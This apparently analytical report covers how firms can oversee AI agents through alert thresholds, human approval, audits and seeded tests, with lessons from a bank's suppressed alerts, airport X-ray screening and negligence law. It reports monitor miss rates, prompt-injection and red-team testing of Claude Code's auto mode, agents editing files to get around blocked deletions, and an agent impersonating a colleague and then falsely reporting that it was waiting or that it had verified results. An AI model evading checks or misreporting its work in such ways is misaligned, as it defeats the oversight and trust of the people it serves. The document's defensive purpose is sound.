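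The bank also set its software's rules to produce no new alert for an account that had produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A 2013 review of just three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth pursuing. Ancker and colleagues suggest reducing repeated alerts to improve people's responses, and this may well work, but the bank's experience shows the danger of assuming that a repeat contains nothing new. It would be safer to add the new activity to the existing alert and return it to an investigator.

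Managers hid the caps from the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which had warned them several times against basing monitoring on staff size. An employee left references to limited resources out of the minutes of a meeting. In 2013, the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

When the bank later re-examined its transactions, mostly from six-month periods, it generated more than 24,000 new alerts and filed 2,121 late reports on over $700 million of suspicious activity. Alert suppression accounted for 1,528 of those reports. The total number of missed reports must be higher, because the bank re-examined only part of the period.

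In February 2018, federal prosecutors charged the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, with two felonies and agreed to defer prosecution for two years. The parent agreed to pay $528 million, which included a $75 million penalty from the Comptroller's office. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but required only $70 million more, because it counted the parent's payment towards the penalty. U.S. Bancorp (2018) gave its total as $613 million.

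The caps were only part of the case. The bank had also failed to monitor money transfers by people who were not its customers, filed about 5,000 inaccurate reports on cash transactions, and delayed reporting a customer who ran an illegal lending scheme. The penalties therefore do not show how much a court or regulator would fine a bank for a badly chosen threshold alone.

FinCEN then imposed a $450,000 personal penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the violations. Boehning, Carey and colleagues date the order to 4 March 2020. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and staff memos had described the shortage of investigators. FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, said LaFontaine had received warnings that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised". His fault lay in how he responded to a known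 problem with the programme, not in missing one suspicious transaction.

The invented firm also considers staffing when it chooses a threshold, as it should, but it treats the number of monitors as something it can change. It compares the cost of hiring more monitors with the harm they would prevent. U.S. Bank treated its staff as fixed, limited alerts to the number they could handle, and stopped collecting the evidence that this was a mistake.

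### How the bank's duty differs from negligence

U.S. Bank broke a duty that the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations set out in advance. A bank must have a programme reasonably designed to ensure that it keeps the required records and files the required reports. The programme must include internal controls, independent testing, training, and a person responsible for daily compliance who has the authority, resources and time to do the job. In a negligence case, by contrast, a court usually decides what care was reasonable only after someone has suffered harm.

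The government also did not have to find a victim or show that a missed report had caused anyone a loss. A customer who sued the invented firm for negligence would have to show harm and causation, and a low catch rate could make causation hard to prove. If monitors stop 70% of the harmful actions they review, the customer can argue that flagging the action would probably have prevented the loss. If they stop only 15%, the firm can reply that its monitors would probably have missed the action even if it had been flagged. The customer would then do better to argue that the firm was careless to overload its monitors.

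However, FinCEN had to show that the bank's violations were wilful, not just careless. In civil cases under this law, wilfulness includes reckless disregard and deliberate blindness to the facts, so the bank did not have to know that it was breaking the law. FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered capping alerts according to staff numbers reckless, and the bank also had its own test results. A firm that chose a poor threshold in good faith, without such warnings, could be negligent without being reckless.

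The remedies also differ, because a penalty punishes a violation and deters others, while negligence damages compensate the injured person for a loss. A bank therefore can't excuse an unfiled report by showing that an investigator's time would have cost more than the report was worth. It can still concentrate its monitoring where the risk is greatest, and FinCEN faulted U.S. Bank because its fixed caps were not based on risk.

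Most firms that use AI agents have no duty to file such reports, but similar records could decide a negligence claim against them. A claimant could use below-threshold tests to estimate the probability of harm, and a rejected request for more monitors to show what the precaution would have cost. Weil notes that courts can also treat breaking a safety law as itself a breach of the duty of care, under a doctrine called negligence per se. If a legislature set minimum staffing or testing requirements for overseeing AI agents, a deployer that ignored them might be unable to defend itself with its own calculation of the best threshold.

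## Which actions should wait for a person

A firm can ask a monitor about a flagged action, forbid it, leave the decision to the automatic check, or let the action run and repair any damage afterwards. Asking a monitor makes sense only when the answer is likely to improve the result.

### A procedure for sorting actions

The right treatment depends on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it, how fast it spreads, and whether a person can judge the action from the evidence shown. A firm can ask four questions about each type of action and stop at the first "yes":

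1. Would the worst plausible mistake cost no more than a few minutes' work? Allow the action and audit a sample later.
2. Could someone reverse the action before the harm spreads? Allow it, and keep a tested way to undo it.
3. Could the firm absorb the worst loss, with no serious harm to outsiders? Let an automatic check decide.
4. Could a person tell from the evidence shown whether the action is safe and wanted? Block it until a person approves.

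If every answer is "no", the firm should either forbid the agent from taking the action or find better evidence and ask the fourth question again.

It is easy to be too optimistic about the second question. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a file system that shows an agent what each command has changed and lets the agent reverse it. In 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. The agent reversed changes in 66 of these tasks, but 35% of the 102 still ended in harm. In a second set of tasks, which included leaks of passwords and other credentials, 21% ended in harm, about the same as with no safeguard, partly because nobody can recall a credential once an agent has sent it. Someone other than the agent therefore needs to decide when to undo a change, and the undo has to work faster than the harm spreads.

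Here is how the procedure would sort six actions.

| Action | Worst plausible mistake | Reversible in time? | Can a person judge it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a project's files | A few wasted minutes | Not needed | Not needed | Allow and audit later |
| Edit code that has saved earlier versions | A broken feature, found before release | Yes | Not needed | Allow with undo |
| Cancel a computing job | A colleague loses a day's results | No | Not needed | Let the check decide |
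| Change the structure of a live customer database | Customers lose records | No | Yes, after a trial run on a copy | Block pending approval |
| Pay $50,000 to a new supplier | The money goes to a fraudster | Often not | Yes, with the contract and invoice | Block pending approval |
| Run "terraform destroy" on a live system | The platform and its backups disappear | No | No, the command does not list what it deletes | Forbid |

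Software can handle the cancelled job well because it can check whether the agent started it. "Terraform destroy" could move from "forbid" to "block pending approval" if the prompt listed everything the command would delete. The firm should also repeat the exercise when circumstances change, since an edit is much harder to reverse if no earlier version of the file was saved.

### How auto mode sorts actions

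Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar scheme. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three tiers. Searches and other read-only actions go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the automatic check.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get a bad action approved, and the tool output because it may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the check sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or invented it. Anthropic now also gives the check some facts that Claude Code gathers itself, such as whether a command would discard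 unsaved work.

A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. The second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* lists what the check blocks by default, including changes to live databases, mass deletion of cloud storage, "terraform destroy" and sending sensitive data to outsiders. Users can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and its exact target. To allow a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, the user also has to name the branch. Some blocks remain even when the user names the action and target. To send company secrets outside, for instance, a user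 has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent returns to manual approval until the user approves the action in question. This rule counts blocks regardless of severity, so it does not stop a single disastrous command that the check allows. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on with other work. A firm that wants a person to approve every database change therefore has to write a rule that always forces a prompt. Without one, each user has to remember to follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes.

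### Results in real use and in outside tests

Anthropic audited flagged sessions for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Anthropic gives no flagging rate for either group, and a difference in those rates could reverse the ranking. For example, if the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the share of all sessions with serious harm would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for auto mode.

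Users also choose their mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. Many users of manual approval have also written rules that let commands run without a prompt, so a harmful action in a manual session may have run without a person seeing it. The comparison is reassuring about auto mode as people use it, but it doesn't measure what would happen if someone switched modes for the same work.

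Outside testing has improved the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the check, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Of these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence of lasting improvement, because Anthropic used the other set to guide its changes.

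Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the extra safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. Willison would like to see more independent confirmation.

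OpenAI has a comparable check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Its miss rate of 9.7% isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used real cases. Codex also runs most actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, and the check reviews only requests to go outside it.

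*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested auto mode on requests that left the target or the risk unclear. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were project file edits that never reached the check. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions overall and 70.3% of those the check reviewed, and it wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The researchers attribute the gap between these miss rates and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. When agents lacked the usual command for deleting something, they often edited a file to get the same result. A firm should therefore sort actions by their effects rather than by the tool used.

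Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode on the tasks with secretly destructive tools, and harm still occurred in 62.7% of them. They were testing a rival system of their own, and both the agent and the check ran on other companies' models, so Anthropic's usual setup might do better. But a more capable model would still struggle if the text it received contained no sign of the danger.

### Whether human approval is still reasonable

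In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did. Under the Hand formula, a firm that relies only on people to approve routine commands would struggle to justify leaving out the check, which is cheap and effective.

The invented firm might do better if its monitors did not decide every flag. If the check blocked all 88 flagged actions, it would prevent $41,500 of loss a day. If monitors decide instead and stop half of the harmful actions, they let through $20,750 of loss to allow 80 harmless actions. That is worthwhile only if each wrongly blocked action would cost the firm more than about $260. At the testers' catch rate, that threshold rises to about $450.

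Wrongly blocking an action will often do much less harm, because the agent can try another way. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, the check reviewed 720 and blocked seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in the other three. At that rate, the firm's 88 blocks would lead to about 38 questions a day, and its monitors would have about 19 minutes for each. The monitors could still approve something harmful, and an agent's second attempt might be no safer than its first. But they would have far more time to investigate each case, and they would see only those where the agent could not proceed without them.

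The best argument for keeping people involved is that software may predict what a user would approve, but it can't consent on the user's behalf. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had authorised it, which asking the user would have settled. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

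The firm could send monitors everything that the first stage of the check blocks and the second stage clears. At Anthropic's rates, monitors would see about one more harmful action a day, along with about 1,600 harmless ones. If they stopped half of the harmful actions, each extra review would prevent about $1.50 of loss, which is less than the review costs. This makes more sense for a few severe types of action, such as changes to live databases.

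People may also have context that the check lacks. A monitor may know that a colleague still needs an old server, or that a customer has threatened to sue. Engineers at two other companies in Vorwerck's article keep some decisions for themselves for similar reasons. One reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and the other does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Vorwerck writes for Anthropic about satisfied customers, so these examples are weak evidence of how common such limits are.

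The testers in the trial were even worse at spotting the commands that the check had missed, so the trial gives little support to the idea that people and software make different mistakes and will each catch what the other misses. Both were judging mainly by text, and a command that looks harmless to one is likely to look harmless to the other. A second reviewer adds more if they have different evidence from the first.

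Anthropic considers auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Few people seem to review hundreds of commands that carefully, but a monitor may manage it for a handful. The firm should therefore allow severe and irreversible actions only if the check does not block them and an informed person approves them.

### Approving a plan or each step

A person can approve a plan once instead of approving each command. In *Osprey* (2025), a system for running AI agents on particle accelerators, the agent must write a complete plan before it uses any tool. Operators can edit or reject individual steps before anything in the accelerator changes. *AgentClick* (2026), a review tool for coding agents, likewise lets users correct a plan before expensive work begins.

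Plans also reveal dangers that separate prompts can hide. Unpacking an old folder looks harmless, and so might a later command to remove duplicates, but together they caused Grigorev to lose his database. Someone reading both steps in one plan is more likely to notice the connection. Reviewing plans also saves a lot of time. Suppose the invented firm's 20,000 daily actions belong to 500 tasks of 40 actions each, and 50 of those tasks affect live systems. Reviewing all 2,000 actions in these 50 tasks for three minutes each would take 100 hours, while reviewing the 50 plans for five minutes each would take just over four hours.

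The monitors could do this as well as answer the 38 questions from blocked agents. At five minutes a question, both jobs together would take 61% of their time. They could not review all 500 plans, which would take almost 42 hours a day.

A plan describes what an agent intends to do, and the agent may have to change course. Approval should therefore specify which systems the agent may use and what limits apply, such as one database and no deletions, and anything beyond that should require new approval. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes that the agent ask about important ambiguities before it carries out a plan, then review any significant changes it made along the way before reporting back. This could help the user notice a departure from the plan, but the agent conducts the review itself, so the firm would still need a separate record of what the agent did.

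People may also accept a plan too readily. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to study data with an AI agent and make a policy recommendation. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The trial doesn't measure how often people accept bad plans, because neither option was wrong, but it suggests that an approved plan may reflect the agent's preferences more than the approver's. Before showing monitors the agent's choice, a firm could ask them to write down their own, although the trial did not test this.

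### What an approver needs to see

An approver needs evidence, independent of the agent's account, of what an action will do. The command's text is not enough. Wu and colleagues point out that the same clean-up command can delete only temporary files in one project but delete the source code in another.

The Caper system first runs each command in a sandbox and records its effects. It reports changed files, attempted network connections, any passwords or keys that the command read, and what it could not observe. An AI model then compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and restores the earlier state if it refuses. Half of all decisions took no more than 3.2 seconds.

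The researchers tested the value of this evidence by pairing each dangerous task with a safe one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the AI approver saw | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

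Predictions made the approver cautious about everything, whereas observations let it tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Leaving out the exact changes to each file's contents raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%.

These approvers were AI models, so the experiment does not show that people would improve as much. When a weaker model was given the observed effects, it wrongly blocked far fewer safe tasks, but the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Good evidence may likewise do little to help a human monitor who is too tired or inexperienced to interpret it.

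A sandbox also can't reverse effects outside it, such as a payment or an email. For the $50,000 payment, the monitor should see the signed contract and bank details that someone has confirmed with the supplier by phone. The agent's summary of the invoice wouldn't be enough, because an agent deceived by a forged invoice would repeat the false details.

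## Using a limited audit budget to find what was missed

However well a firm sorts actions, some harmful ones will run unnoticed. The firm's audit budget is the number of actions, or hours of review, that it can assign to people. In research on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be trying to cause harm, human audits are treated as scarce and reserved for the most suspicious actions. But a firm also needs to know how many harmful actions its automatic check scores as safe and how many its monitors fail to recognise. It should therefore use some of the budget to audit a random sample of the other actions and some for seeded tests.

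### Where the missed actions are

At the middle threshold, the invented firm's check flags 400 actions a day. Eight of these are harmful, and the firm's two monitors approve 3.6 of them. Two more harmful actions are among the 19,600 that the check doesn't flag, one in the 1,600 with the next-highest risk scores and one in the remaining 18,000.

Suppose the firm also pays an auditor to examine 100 completed actions a day. If each action takes three minutes to examine and the auditor costs about a dollar a minute, the daily audit takes five hours and costs about $300. The table shows how often the auditor would find a harmful action, assuming the auditor recognises every one in the sample.

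| Actions the auditor samples | Number a day | Harmful | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged actions that monitors approved | about 396 | 3.6 | 1.1 days |
| Unflagged actions with the next-highest scores | 1,600 | 1 | 16 days |
| All other unflagged actions | 18,000 | 1 | 180 days |
| All unflagged actions together | 19,600 | 2 | 98 days |

The flagged actions that monitors approved are by far the best place to look. Auditing them would pay for itself if finding mistakes promptly let the firm recover about 7% of each $5,000 loss, for instance by restoring deleted data before anyone needed it. The auditor also has three minutes for each action, compared with the monitors' 1.8, and can look at evidence they didn't have, such as the state of the files afterwards.

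Auditing the actions that scored just below the flagging threshold is a form of below-threshold testing, which U.S. Bank carried out and then stopped. It finds harmful actions about six times as fast as randomly sampling all unflagged actions, but it can't reveal the kinds of harm that the check always scores low, such as agents sending customer data to the wrong address.

Financial auditors face the same problem. They pick out large or unusual transactions to find errors, but they use a random sample to estimate how common errors are, because the error rate among hand-picked items is weak evidence about the rest. The firm can do both if it keeps the results separate and weights them. If it audits 50 of the 1,600 higher-scoring actions each day and 50 of the 18,000 others, each harmful action found in the higher-scoring group represents about 32, and each one found in the other group represents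 about 360. Adding up the harmful actions found without weighting them would make the low-scoring actions look much safer than they are.

### What a clean random audit can rule out

A random audit of 100 unflagged actions a day would find a harmful one about every 98 days on average. The auditor would have a 74% chance of finding nothing in the first 30 days, and a manager might then conclude that the check misses almost nothing.

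The calculation behind a safer conclusion is short. If a share p of unflagged actions is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen actions are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The firm can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean result very unlikely, usually meaning a chance below 5%. The limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

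p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty days without a find amount to 3,000 clean audits, so the firm can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would mean 20 harmful actions a day among the 19,600, ten times the true number, and losses of $100,000 a day. To lower the limit to four a day, the firm would need 14,700 clean audits, which would take 147 days. Because two actions a day are harmful, the auditor would have a 78% chance of finding at least one in that time, and the limit would then be higher than four.

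The rule also holds only if the auditor never misses anything. If the auditor recognises only a share r of harmful actions, the limit becomes 3 / (r × n). The limit would work out to 40 harmful actions a day for an auditor who recognised half, and about 144 for one who did no better than Anthropic's testers. Software should choose the sample, because the sample is no longer random if the auditor skips long scripts. The firm should also restart the count after a major change to its agents, because clean audits of the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

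Random auditing is a poor way to recover individual losses because each find costs $29,400. It is more useful for discovering problems that recur. If one find led to a new rule that prevented one harmful action a day, the firm would recover the cost within six days. Random audits can also reveal a sudden large failure. If an update made 1% of unflagged actions harmful, the auditor would find about one a day. This matters most for harm that nobody reports, such as a leaked password, since customers would complain about a missing database anyway.

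### Measuring the catch rate with seeded tests

To count the harmful actions that monitors approved, an auditor has to judge each action correctly. In a seeded test, the firm already knows the right answer. It can also insert a seeded command before the automatic check to see whether the check and the monitors together would stop it.

Suppose the firm hires two more monitors, hoping to raise the catch rate from 55% to 70%, and then runs 100 seeded tests. The monitors catch 70. Another 100 tests would probably give a slightly different number, so the firm needs a range. If the true catch rate is p, results from 100 tests have a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / 100). A 95% interval includes every value of p for which the observed 70% lies within 1.96 standard errors:

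|0.70 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 100).

Solving this gives a range of about 60% to 78% for the catch rate. The firm can be fairly confident that the rate is now above 55%, but prevented losses still differ by $7,200 a day between the two ends of the range. Halving the width of the range would take about 400 tests.

If the firm seeded 2% of the flags, it would run eight tests a day and reach 100 in 13 working days, using about half an hour of the monitors' time each day. Each of the four monitors would get only about 25 tests. A monitor who caught 17 of 25 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 48% to 83%, so the firm should not reward or discipline anyone on that basis.

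Seeded tests reveal nothing about the harmful actions that the check fails to flag, unless the firm also tests the check. They also cover only the kinds of harm that someone at the firm has thought of. A random audit can find other kinds, but slowly.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have used seeded tests, called threat image projection, for decades. The system usually adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the system added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

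The largest body of results is in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, which analysed 1,199,838 false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The average detection rate started below 90% and rose. Screeners may have become more skilled, or come to recognise the stored images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. The study couldn't separate these explanations and had no comparison group that worked without false threats, so the rise is weak evidence that the system improved the detection of real weapons.

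The study gives better evidence that the scores measure a real skill. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who were one standard deviation better at finding false threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But across 1,184 covert tests, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the false threats. The invented firm should likewise expect its monitors' real catch rate to be somewhat lower than their score on seeded tests.

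The airport needed many tests to tell good screeners from weak ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. In the first half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took 93 false threats per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum recommended when a score has consequences for someone, took 159. By the last half-year these numbers had roughly doubled, to 189 and 324, because most screeners were finding nearly every false threat and so their scores had become too similar. A firm whose monitors catch almost every seeded command should therefore make the commands harder to detect.

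### Whether seeding improves detection

Laboratory experiments test this more directly. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013) describes one in which 108 people watched surveillance video for two hours while counting hats. Those who saw 2 threats missed about 45% of them, while those who saw 25 missed 25%, which fits the low-prevalence effect. But *CCTV* reports that in an experiment with 73 people, inserting artificial objects into a 90-minute video from an industrial plant produced no statistically significant benefit.

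People who expect more targets may report more of them, whether or not they are there. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of spending the same amount of effort on simulated mammograms. In one, two people read each image. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to examine extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. With the extra images, people probably found more of the real targets, but when the targets looked like simulated tumours, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. People did not get better at telling images with targets from images without them. The participants were mostly students with no medical training, and they knew about the extra images.

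Other researchers have tried short bursts of frequent targets. In *Low target prevalence*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies for missed rare targets, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts with feedback raised detection. False alarms also rose. Chen and Howe cite two later studies, of cervical cancer screeners and airport screeners, in which bursts also improved sensitivity. The effect fades within a few dozen items, so a single training session at the start of the week would probably not be enough.

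More false alarms are a serious drawback in cancer screening, where each one can lead to a frightening and unnecessary biopsy, but they may be acceptable at the firm. Suppose seeding raised its monitors' catch rate by five percentage points, but also raised the share of harmless flagged actions they stopped from 2% to 6%. Each day, the monitors would prevent another $2,000 in losses and wrongly stop about 16 more actions. The firm would gain as long as each wrongful stop cost less than about $125.

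### Unrealistic seeds, learned patterns and distrust

Seeded tests can overstate the catch rate if monitors can tell that the tests are fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 fake threat images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of the images of bags.

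Although there are many of these flaws, they seem to have little effect on the miss rate. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images. Threats that lined up badly with the objects around them were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The equivalent flaw in a seeded command might be a server name that doesn't exist or a request unrelated to the agent's task. The firm can avoid most such flaws by adapting commands from its own past incidents.

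Monitors may also learn when to expect a test, or arrange it themselves. Stefani (1999), in *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment*, describes how operators at two American airports obtained passwords meant for their supervisors. Some switched the false images off. At one airport, operators changed the frequency from one image per 50 bags, with random variation, to exactly one every three bags, so they could predict when each image would appear. Stefani, an official in the transport department's inspector general's office, advised the Federal Aviation Administration not to rely on the data until proper controls had been working for some time.

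Feedback about tests can also mislead people. A screener who presses the button and learns that the item is not a test may assume the bag is safe, because every threat in months of work has been fake. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests for this reason. A firm that tells monitors "this was not a test" could falsely reassure them in the same way, just when they have spotted something real. Revealing a test only after the monitor has made a final decision would be safer.

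Monitors have reason to distrust tests that can reduce their pay or get them fired. The European Union requires extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a set level, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Managers can't always trust the results either. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported required test data for 2009 to 2014. It also found that the national screening agency considered the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable. The firm should tell monitors that it runs seeded tests, keep the schedule out of their control, and use the results to adjust workloads before using them to judge individuals.

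### What an auditor should read

A harmful action can look reasonable on its own, so an auditor has to decide how much of the surrounding task to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of its two collections, this error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through, or around the seventh action in a task of 40. The failure usually appeared much later.

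The end of a run can be misleading. In one example from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An auditor who read only those turns would think the agent was waiting patiently for an unhelpful colleague.

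In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of these 68 runs. In 41, they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify the results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

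An auditor should start with the user's request and the plan and facts that the agent adopted in its first few steps. The auditor should then list what would have to be true for the harmful action to be reasonable, and search the output of the agent's tools for evidence on each point. Auditors should be especially suspicious of claims with no source, because in 26% of the runs the original error was something an agent had made up. They should read the agent's closing summary last.

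The percentages are less certain than the general advice. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether people would agree with it. In 59% of the 88 runs, Claude placed the original error within one step of the decisive mistake that human annotators had marked, although the two labels are defined slightly differently. The runs were mostly question-answering and programming tasks in sandboxes. All of them had failed, so the study does not show how often successful runs also contain contrary evidence. A firm that treated every contradiction as a warning might flag many harmless tasks.

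Reading a task from the beginning takes longer, but the firm can keep the total audit time the same by sampling whole tasks instead of single actions. At 40 actions a task, the time for 100 separate audits is enough to read two and a half tasks in full, or 75 tasks over 30 days. If all 75 were clean, the rule of three would put the share of harmful tasks at no more than about 4%, or 20 of the firm's 500 daily tasks. If each of those 20 contained one harmful action, the upper limit on harmful actions would be the same as after 3,000 clean audits of separate actions, and the auditor would have had a much better chance of recognising the harm.

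## When a missed alert is the monitor's fault

An audit may find that a monitor reviewed and approved a harmful action. If the monitor missed only that one command, being careful for the rest of the day is usually no defence in a negligence case, because courts judge how the person acted at the moment that caused the harm.

### Liability for a single miss

In the American case *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co* (1931), a roller coaster employee had to brake every car at a curve. The employee failed to brake one car, for reasons nobody explained, and it left the track. The court held that the miss was negligence in itself. The legal scholar Mark Grady discusses the case in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (1994) and calls such a miss a compliance error, an inadvertent failure to take a precaution as often as the law requires.

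Courts can use the Hand formula to decide how good a precaution must be and how often someone must take it. For example, an airline might have to inspect a cargo door only once before each take-off, because a second inspection would cost more than it was worth. But courts seldom weigh costs and benefits when deciding how reliably the inspector must keep to that schedule. They generally require the inspector never to miss an inspection, although even a reasonable inspector may forget once or twice in a career. Grady therefore sees a pocket of strict liability (liability without fault) within the negligence rule.

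Errors are almost certain when people have to repeat a precaution many times. Grady cites an estimate that drivers make 20 decisions a mile and one error every two miles, but injure someone only once every 430,000 miles. Suppose one of the invented firm's monitors reviews 200 flagged actions a day, four of them harmful, and lapses in one review in 100. This monitor would miss a harmful action through lapses alone about once every 25 working days, or ten times a year. A court could treat each of those misses as negligence.

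Being busy is rarely an excuse. In *Mackey v. Allen* (1965), a pharmacist forgot to lock a basement door after a delivery, and a visitor who mistook it for a clinic's door fell down the steps. The pharmacist had been filling prescriptions at the time, but this was never an issue in the case. The court held the pharmacist liable for forgetting the lock and the clinic liable for failing to put up a warning sign. One person's lapse and another's failure to install a cheap safeguard can both be negligent causes of the same accident.

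Courts excuse some failures. Drivers who crash because of a sudden sneeze or an unforeseeable faint are usually not liable, since they did not control what happened. Very occasionally, a jury forgives a distraction. In a 1995 Minnesota case, a police officer hit the car in front after looking away from the traffic for a moment to hang up a radio microphone. The jury found the officer not negligent, and the appeals court let the verdict stand.

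Grady gives a practical reason for the general strictness, which is that a careful person's lapse looks exactly like a habitually careless person's. To tell them apart, a court would have to hear friends and colleagues describe the defendant's habits, and would end up trying the defendant's character. In *Accidents and Aggregates*, Fennell (2018) agrees that courts look only at the moment of the accident, and doubts that they should necessarily look at more. She points out that people tend to judge machines, however, by their overall error rate. A firm may therefore seem careful for using an automatic check that misses 17% of harmful actions, while a monitor may seem careless for missing one.

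### First-order and second-order precaution

The law professors Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat think courts should sometimes consider more than the moment of the accident. In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* (2014), they imagine a driver on the long, straight road from San Francisco to Los Angeles, where the speed limit is 70 mph. The driver aims for 65 but has no cruise control. Near the end of the trip, the car drifts up to 73 and the driver has an accident that would not have happened at 70 or less. Under the usual rule, the driver is liable even after making a reasonable effort to keep a steady speed.

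Cooter and Porat call the driver's actual speed a first-order precaution, because it directly affects the chance of an accident. A second-order precaution is a step that makes lapses rarer or less harmful, such as sleeping well the night before, stopping for a rest or checking the speedometer. Drivers can choose their second-order precautions but have only imperfect control over their first-order ones.

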